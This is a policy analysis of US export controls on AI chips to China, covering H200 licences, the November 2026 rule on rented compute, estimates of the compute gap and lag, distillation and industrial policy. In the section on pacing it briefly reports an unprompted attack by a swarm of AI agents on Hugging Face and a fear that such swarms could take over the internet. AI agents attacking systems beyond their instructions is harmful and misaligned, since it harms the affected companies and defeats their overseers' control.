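In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's latest chips, and a comparable chip from its competitor AMD. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, would judge each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Sellers could export no more than half as many chips to China as they sold to American customers, they had to check who their customers were, and the US government would take 25% of the revenue. Brookings notes that some commentators consider this payment an illegal licence fee.

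Companies asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips to Chinese customers, and BIS approved about 880,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, then limited imports. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible. By August, some H200s had arrived under case-by-case Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that they came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

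Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China, including those Washington had approved. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was making major changes in the company's market. Because Washington, Beijing and finally Nvidia all limited sales, the episode is poor evidence of what free trade in older chips would do.

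### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on it. The 2023 controls barred exporting chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether renting out time on the chips counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way.

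BIS closed this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers companies with a parent company in one of those countries.

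A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an older chip of the same generation as the H200, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 / (990 × 16) ≈ 758

Roughly 750 chips is less than 1% of the 100,000 in the largest American training cluster described in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis from before the end of 2025. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips could answer many users' questions, but they would be poorly suited to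 training one large model, which requires chips to work closely together.

The same administration had approved direct sales of more than a thousand times as many chips of similar power. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to let China have older chips but not the newest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took roughly this position in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), saying that the proper restrictions were in place now that the government had curtailed remote access. But the threshold depends on total performance, so it also covers H200s once a data centre has enough of them.

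Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a data centre's chips train models for Chinese companies. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review (2026) describes an exemption for compute that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which video to show next.

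Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted to China from there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if sellers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore build data centres in Malaysia without this licence, as long as it doesn't rent too much of the capacity to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, unless the deal involves only preapproved entities.

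The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exporting the parameters of certain models. This changed little in practice because BIS had already stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

BIS now claims that renting compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the House of Representatives voting 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill meant to close a legal gap that allowed such rentals.

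The press release, BIS (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips". The administration now uses "super intelligence" for technology that earlier rules called AI, so the phrase isn't a forecast. BIS's stated reason is that companies shouldn't be able to get around existing limits by renting, and that reason would apply whether AGI was two years away or twenty.

As of 1 December, lawyers described the rule as still in force and mentioned no amendments. BIS is taking comments until January 2027. It may also add more countries to the list and penalise those that tolerate evasion, perhaps by restricting imports from them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS will need help from other governments, but Trump's trade war has alienated many countries in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German news digest,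 mentions the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China.

### If self-improving AI is near and hard to copy

Anthropic supports export controls. It argues that the side with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, and that this advantage compounds as models do more of the research.

Anthropic expects transformative AI in 2028 and thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by then. To do so, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling and remote access to chips, restrict chipmaking equipment further, and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. In Anthropic's scenario where Washington doesn't do this, Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028, and China gains more from them because it adopts them faster.

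This reasoning is more persuasive if research continues to need many experiments, because a chip shortage would then directly slow China's automated research. If models could make progress with few experiments, China could automate research with the chips it already has. So the same scarcity of compute that makes runaway self-improvement less likely also makes export controls more effective.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12-to-24-month lead, and it has an interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers for customers. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Refusing to sell them chips would not produce the lead without effective measures against all three.

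CSIS treats controls and the build-up of American compute as two halves of one strategy. It says planners believe the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". In its view, the most important question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American training runs. CSIS thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and might keep up as they grew to 500,000. It expected this patchwork approach to fail only when a single frontier model needed millions of chips, by about 2030.

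If that is right, a forecast of AGI in 2028 weakens the case for controls, since AGI would arrive before the shortage became decisive. The policy would work best in the early 2030s, provided China could not yet make enough of its own chips. Anthropic's argument doesn't have this problem, because a shortage of chips for experiments slows research from the start. OpenAI used a large share of its research compute for experiments in 2024, which favours Anthropic's argument.

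At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea so that Boeing could make a profit, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). The comparison holds only if extra compute would decide which country first had AI powerful enough to change the balance of power, and that is disputed. Companies can also use an H200 chip to run a search engine or look for new drugs.

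### If it is distant or easy to copy

Brookings argues that strict controls make little sense if superintelligence isn't imminent, and its premise was that AI progress had reached a plateau by February 2026. The controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, Chinese suppliers take their place, and Chinese laboratories build good models anyway. The company Zhipu, for example, built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

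The best models kept improving all year, which counts against the premise but doesn't refute the conditional. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045, perhaps because it needs breakthroughs that nobody has made, can accept that progress is fast and still use Brookings' reasoning. The failure of the premise removes one argument against strict controls, but it doesn't show that they are right.

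The conditional has weaknesses of its own. Brookings, citing Sullivan and Feldman's article, says that superintelligence, if achievable, will be hard to imitate quickly. But Sullivan and Feldman treat imitation as a separate question. A person could expect superintelligence soon but oppose controls because they think rivals would copy it within months. Brookings also says little about military uses, beyond mentioning that sellers must check their customers.

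The lost revenue may be smaller than it sounds. If H200 sales to China continued at the pace of the three months to October, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year, or about $38 billion over four years. The earlier break-even calculation assumed, for illustration, a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, a 50% chance that a lead would last, and a value of $5 trillion for keeping it. On those assumptions, a ban would be worth $38 billion if it raised the chance of keeping the lead by about 5 percentage points.

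Freer sales could bring in much more. If Chinese companies had bought all 3.4 million chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would have paid $85 billion, and the ban would have to add about 11 points. But revenue overstates the country's loss, because chips cost money to make and Nvidia can sell much of the same output to other buyers as long as demand exceeds supply.

The argument about China's self-reliance concerns a longer period. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD have lobbied for freedom to sell AI hardware to China, arguing that it helps American national security. One defense of that claim is that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, Huawei has less revenue to spend on catching up, and Washington can still withhold the chips later. Suppose controls delayed Chinese AI by two years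 in the 2020s but gave China a complete chip industry by 2035. That would leave Washington worse off if AGI arrived in 2040, but if AGI arrived in 2030, the Chinese industry would come too late to matter.

Beijing's behaviour suggests that selling older chips to China wouldn't slow its domestic chip industry much. Anthropic points out that China began its large chip investment programmes years before the controls, and that when Washington permitted sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited them. The controls probably still strengthened the effort, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee that China was trying to localise nearly every part of its chip supply chain in the face of the controls, and that Chinese laboratories had turned to more efficient algorithms to make up for scarce compute.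 Anthropic replies that finding such algorithms also takes compute.

### Reasons for controls that need no AGI

Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also reports that developers of the web browser Firefox used the AI model Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model before anyone else could use the same skill to break into other countries' networks. Anthropic is also concerned about repression, which has always required large numbers of people to watch and punish others, because AI could do much of that work.

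These reasons don't all support the same controls. An army can run an existing model on far fewer chips than it takes to train a new one, so limits on chip sales would do little to stop it from using a DeepSeek model. The limits could do more to delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, because developing a frontier model takes a lot of compute. Even a year's delay would be useful if defenders spent it fixing their software.

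Selling only to civilian customers is difficult when the customers are so large. About 31% of the chips that BIS had approved by May were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon now lists as having links to the Chinese military. Tencent has been listed since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after BIS had issued the licences. Being listed doesn't prove that the armed forces would have used the chips, but an American exporter would struggle to find out what Tencent did with 150,000 of them.

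### Reasons to sell even if AGI is near

If the greatest danger is that people lose control of advanced AI, the United States and China may need an agreement to slow down, and chip restrictions meant to keep China behind could make that harder. Observer reports that Hassabis called international cooperation on safety standards "vitally needed" at Davos. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant.

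Anthropic expects the opposite effect on cooperation. It thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because Washington can then influence AI safety in China. It also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing. Both effects are plausible, because a country that is far behind has more reason to agree to limits on the leader but also more reason to suspect that the leader wants to make the gap permanent.

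There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In September 2026, while the chip controls were in force, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so controls don't prevent all cooperation. But a hotline requires much less trust than a limit on training that inspectors would have to verify. In his November essay, Amodei says Washington should pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". But if Beijing would accept a verified limit only in return for chips, Washington would have to choose between the limit and the controls.

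### How far a lead allows a country to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, connects chip controls to safety in a different way. He calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

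He proposes that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Until there is such an agreement, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which is partly why he supports chip controls and measures against distillation.

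The limit can be put as a formula. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its previous pace, while China continues at that pace. The lead disappears after:

L / (1 − v) months

If Sullivan's estimate of a six-month lead is right, American developers could work at half speed for a year before using up the lead. They would make six months' progress in twelve months, which would give safety researchers six extra months. At three quarters of full speed, the lead would last two years, but the researchers would still gain only six months, because the time gained always equals the lead used up.

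Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, six months is too short, and the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper would be just enough.

The formula assumes that China would advance as quickly without new American models to copy. Anthropic's own account of distillation makes this doubtful. If half of China's progress came from copying, halving the pace of American developers would slow China to three quarters of its old pace. The six-month lead would then last two years, and safety researchers would gain a year. Amodei's limit may therefore be too strict, especially if companies also kept their strongest models away from anyone who might distil them.

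Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, objects that nobody says how large a lead is enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far. She infers from the policies that the answer is always "the larger, the better". If so, waiting to get further ahead can postpone limits on AI development indefinitely. President Trump has opposed slowing down at all, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), which also leaves open how large a lead would be enough.

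Qian thinks people in Washington overrate China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China's advantage in data is doubtful too, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

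These are good reasons to doubt that China would overtake the United States during a short slowdown. But the point about electricity holds only while China is short of advanced chips, so it supports keeping the controls for as long as the slowdown lasts. Qian's objection is a bigger problem for the politics of pacing than for the controls.

Amodei's figures suggest an answer to her question, though he doesn't present them that way. If safety work needs an extra year or two, a lead of 12 to 24 months is enough, and a government could commit in advance to slow its companies down once the lead reached a stated size. It would have to specify how to measure the lead. Comparing released models would miss any that a laboratory kept for its own research. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants might therefore have to assess the American models, but nobody has proposed a reliable way to assess the Chinese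 ones.

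## Estimating how far chip controls slow a rival

The United States probably has between 6 and 16 times as much compute as China, yet the best public Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones. Outsiders can't assess models that Chinese laboratories keep private. Strict controls could double the compute gap in 2027. By 2030, they would probably add between one and six months to the capability lag, and they would have a much larger effect on how many AI systems China could run.

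### From a refused licence to a weaker model

Suppose the US government refuses a licence to export 100,000 chips to a Chinese company. The company then has less compute, unless it rents chips, smuggles them or buys Chinese ones. It can run fewer experiments, and must train a smaller model or take longer to train a large one. It also serves fewer customers, so it earns less. Some months later, it releases a weaker model than it otherwise would have.

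Chip controls can take a long time to have their full effect, because existing chips keep working and companies stockpile more before a control begins. In December 2024, the United States banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, and that Huawei would use up its share during 2026. The full shortage would therefore come about two years after the ban.

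The chain is weakest at the last step, from compute to capability, because a company short of chips can learn from a stronger company's models. Enforcement is the next weakest step. The link between compute and deployment is much stronger, since even a copied or stolen model needs chips to run. If two countries have equally good models but one has twelve times the compute, that country can run about twelve times as many copies, including copies that do AI research.

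### Why estimates of the compute gap disagree

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Rhodium Group, a research firm, uses a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 for 2027. Other published ratios compare only one year's production. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. With unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it estimated 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

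Comparing one year's chip production exaggerates the gap in compute available to American and Chinese companies, because much of China's compute comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027.

Nobody knows China's total precisely. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated it in two independent ways, by adding up known chip supplies and by working out how many chips China would need for its models. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the arithmetic one Nvidia H100 can do. Even so, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its estimate only to within a factor of ten. ChinaTalk's November figures put rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the supply, which implies a total of about 6 million. Some of the increase may be real growth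 and some a change of method. Uncertainty this large is enough to account for most of the difference between a gap of 16 times and one of 7.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress restrict rented compute, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

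The transactional policy has some advantages for Washington. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that officials may have left renting unregulated on purpose, because renting let them see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept business for American firms, and gave Washington something to withdraw later.

The compute gap in 2030 depends on both the policy and how fast China's own chip production grows:

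| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says the gap doubles from 6 times to 12 under strict enforcement but peaks at 7 under the transactional policy. Both scenarios probably start from a gap of about 6, which rises slightly under the transactional policy before licensed renting brings it down. The 6 could also be the gap that Rhodium would expect in 2027 without stricter enforcement. Either way, the 2027 gap is 7 times under the transactional policy and 12 times under strict enforcement.

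If American compute in 2030 is set at 100 in every scenario, China has about 6 under strict enforcement and slow growth in Chinese chip production. The transactional policy and fast growth in Chinese production each add about 14 on their own, and with both, China has 33. Access to American chips would therefore be worth about as much to China in 2030 as a successful chip industry of its own.

Rhodium compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. A chip in Virginia that Tencent rented could therefore count on both sides. An American company's chips in Malaysia would count on neither side unless a Chinese firm used them. The ratios are a rough guide to what each country's companies could do.

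Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the people with most influence over Trump keep changing. In that case, Beijing would continue to build its own industry while American controls leaked.

### How much China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful, based on their specifications, so their total computing power would be about 25 times that of Huawei's.

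| Year and assumption | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Less than 4% |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

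Huawei's output hardly grows between the first two rows because its stock of foreign memory runs out. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The third row assumes more than $40 billion of smuggled memory, an amount Epoch AI calls implausibly large. By 2028, as Chinese memory production expands, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors accounts for more of the shortfall.

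The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result with more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) sound much more worried about China's capacity. They think China's existing machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei's main AI chips contain two dies each. Making 1.5 million of them takes about three million dies. The chips also need memory, so printing more dies would not produce more finished AI chips while memory was scarce.

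Total arithmetic understates how useful Huawei's chips are for running models, because speed at that task often depends more on how fast data moves between memory and processor. Measured by that data rate, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, about three times its share by arithmetic. But Huawei's software is years behind, which makes the chips harder to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, but returned to Nvidia's chips after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run.

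Epoch AI's estimates make Rhodium's slow-growth case look more likely than its fast-growth case. China would struggle to add 14 units of compute for every 100 American units by 2030 if Huawei were making only about 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would contribute too, but they compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

### How much arrives through smuggling and renting

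Rented chips matter more than their share of China's total compute suggests, because they often sit in large clusters suited to training frontier models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provide a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it can use for frontier training. These estimates are unstable. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, which ChinaTalk published earlier the same month, put their share of the total at two fifths.

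ChinaTalk measures the effect of November's rule on rented chips by how much later China reaches a given amount of frontier compute than it would have without the rule. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops add a little over a month to this delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

Much of this compute is easy to find. About 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. But the rule's exemption for recommendation systems could undo much of its effect. DayOne, which runs two of the three sites, earns 69% of its revenue from one company that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the chips at these sites are used to recommend videos,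 the rule wouldn't apply to those chips. The rule also doesn't currently cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

Smuggling is harder to measure because court cases and investigations reveal only part of it. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be almost 190,000 chips, though the number used by Chinese companies has not been established. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation and delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for months before imposing them on 23 November.

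Enforcement can work when other governments cooperate. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

### Why a sixteenfold gap becomes a lag of months

80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months in data up to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a shorter lag in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute judged leading Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to match closed models released four to seven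 months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Government evaluators reached a similar figure for cyber skills. A joint American and British assessment put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to them.

A lag in months can be misleading when progress comes in jumps. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At a rate of 14 or 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months. The four-month figure measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and this can be shorter than the time the follower will need to match the leader's newest model.

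A difference in test scores does not convert directly into time either. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, but on a test that most models nearly pass, a gap that small could represent a month of progress or a year.

The lag is much smaller than the compute gap suggests because each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the one before. A simple formula shows the effect:

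lag in months = 12 × log(R) / log(G)

R is the compute gap, and G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, G is 12. A 16-fold gap then gives a lag of 13 months, which matches the 80,000 Hours figure for compute alone.

Copying through distillation can explain why the measured lag is only half as long. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would reduce a 16-fold gap to 4-fold and, with G at 12, cut the lag from 13 months to just under 7.

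| Compute gap | Lag from compute alone | Lag if copying halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 17 times | 14 months | 7 months |

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the lag for models in 2030 under Rhodium's scenarios. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement adds about six months to the lag compared with the transactional policy, or three months if copying halves the lag. If production grows quickly, strict enforcement adds about two and a half months, or a little over one month with copying. These estimates assume that both countries use equally good algorithms, so they are too low if companies with more chips also find better algorithms first.

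If automated research increases G, the same compute gap produces a shorter lag. If the pace of progress doubles, a 13-month lag shrinks to six and a half months, but the difference between the two countries' models stays the same. A government that tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that China was catching up.

The estimated contribution of copying also depends on the compute gap. If the gap is 6 times instead of 16, compute alone predicts a lag of under nine months, and copying has to explain only about two months of the difference from the measured lag. Just Security adds that outsiders struggle to measure how much capability any one distillation campaign produces.

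The amount of copying is certainly large. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Anthropic's report that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is especially useful because American companies now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, and their models' answers pass on some of what the models learned from that training. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

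In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies also use published research, efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and sometimes stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help, instead of six or seven.

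Measures against copying might therefore add as much to the lag as strict chip controls would. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it warns that the effect may not last and that it might lose 5% to 7% of its revenue. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. Chip controls and measures against copying reinforce each other, because a company that can't copy needs more chips for its own experiments.

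In the earlier break-even sum, these extra months help determine how much a restriction raises the chance of keeping the lead.

### When each control takes effect

Limits on selling or renting chips work fastest. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the compute gap in 2027, and ChinaTalk estimates the delay the rental rule will have caused by the end of 2028. The rule may already be having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported within weeks of the rule that Zhipu had postponed model releases because it lacked chips. But this is weak evidence, because it concerns only one company and American defences against distillation changed at about the same time.

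Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to affect AI, because they limit the plants China can build next. The United States and the Netherlands have kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, out of China since 2019. Epoch AI expects this to keep the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at or below the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. China's own advanced machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

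China can still buy many older machines. Tech Policy Press reports that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to stop selling such machines to anyone in China and stop servicing those already there. Since a chip plant can take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, a ban on new machines in 2027 would have most of its effect around 2030 or later. A ban on servicing could work sooner by reducing output from existing plants. In Rhodium's scenarios, equipment controls would matter mainly by making slow growth in Chinese production more likely. Under strict enforcement, slow growth would make the gap 17 times rather than 5 times.

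The push for self-reliance is slower still. Tech Policy Press argues that Huawei has been the main beneficiary of the controls. Christophe Fouquet, who runs the Dutch equipment maker ASML, makes a similar argument about lithography. Counterspin's *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions* quotes him warning that completely frustrating a country invites it to invest two or three times as hard in its own technology. ASML would profit from selling more machines, but the mechanism is plausible.

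Epoch AI describes how Huawei's software could improve if Chinese laboratories have to use its chips. The laboratories would find faults, Huawei would fix them, and the chips would become more attractive to other customers. Huawei also plans to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking processor layers. It expects to first use this method in an AI chip in 2030, and aims for transistor density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Both dates depend on manufacturing advances it hasn't yet made.

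Rhodium's figures also indicate how strong this backlash would have to be to cancel the benefit of strict enforcement in 2030. If strict enforcement caused fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional policy guaranteed slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement's only gain by then would be a larger lead in the earlier years. If the effect on Chinese production were any weaker, the 2030 gap would still be larger under strict enforcement. That is a good argument against the claim that controls have already backfired, but it doesn't cover the 2030s, when a stronger Chinese industry could keep growing.

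| Control | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and rented compute | Helps most if enforcement is strict from early 2027 | Helps if China's own output is still small | Probably little help; may backfire by building up Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Helps by limiting Huawei's output | Helps less as Chinese memory production grows | Probably little help; may backfire by building up Chinese memory makers |
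| Chipmaking equipment | Existing controls help; new ones mostly come too late | Probably helps most | Uncertain; may backfire if China develops its own machines |

These judgements are inferences from the timing estimates. They are least certain for 2040, because by then China would have had more than twenty years since the first lithography restrictions to develop its own machines. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, while the United States and its allies dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. A complete domestic chip industry would add to China's strengths.

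## Deciding what industrial policy should fund

Unlike export controls, which slow a rival down, industrial policy tries to speed up the country that pays for it. A government can put money and authority into chip plants, data centres and their power supply, a state-led project to build frontier AI, or the adoption of AI. These take effect at very different speeds, so the choice between them depends partly on when AGI is expected.

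Faster permits and more electricity are the safest choice, because they are useful whether AGI arrives in 2029 or never. Support for AI adoption is nearly as safe, though governments measure its results badly. Chip plants are worth subsidising mainly as insurance. A state-led frontier project makes sense in only a few possible futures. Public guarantees for data centres are a bet on early AGI, and taxpayers bear the losses if it fails.

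| Use of public money | Time before it has much effect | When it pays best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | 2.5 to 6.5 years | AGI comes after the early 2030s, or Taiwan's exports stop | The plant opens too late |
| Data centres and power | One to three years for buildings, often longer for power | AGI is a few years away | Revenue doesn't cover the debts |
| State-led frontier project | Probably two years or more | Self-improving AI is near and hard to copy | It duplicates private laboratories and provokes rivals |
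| Adoption | Months for software, a decade or more for whole organisations | AGI is distant, or AI is easy to copy | Firms take the subsidy and work as before |

The figures for chip plants are the construction times that RAND cites, and the other lead times are rough estimates.

### Grants, shares and tariffs for chip plants

The United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to a presidential proclamation quoted in The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips*. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion in manufacturing grants to raise that share, and added a tax credit for building plants. Intel won the largest award, up to $7.865 billion, which the Commerce Department was to pay in stages as Intel finished buildings and reached production targets.

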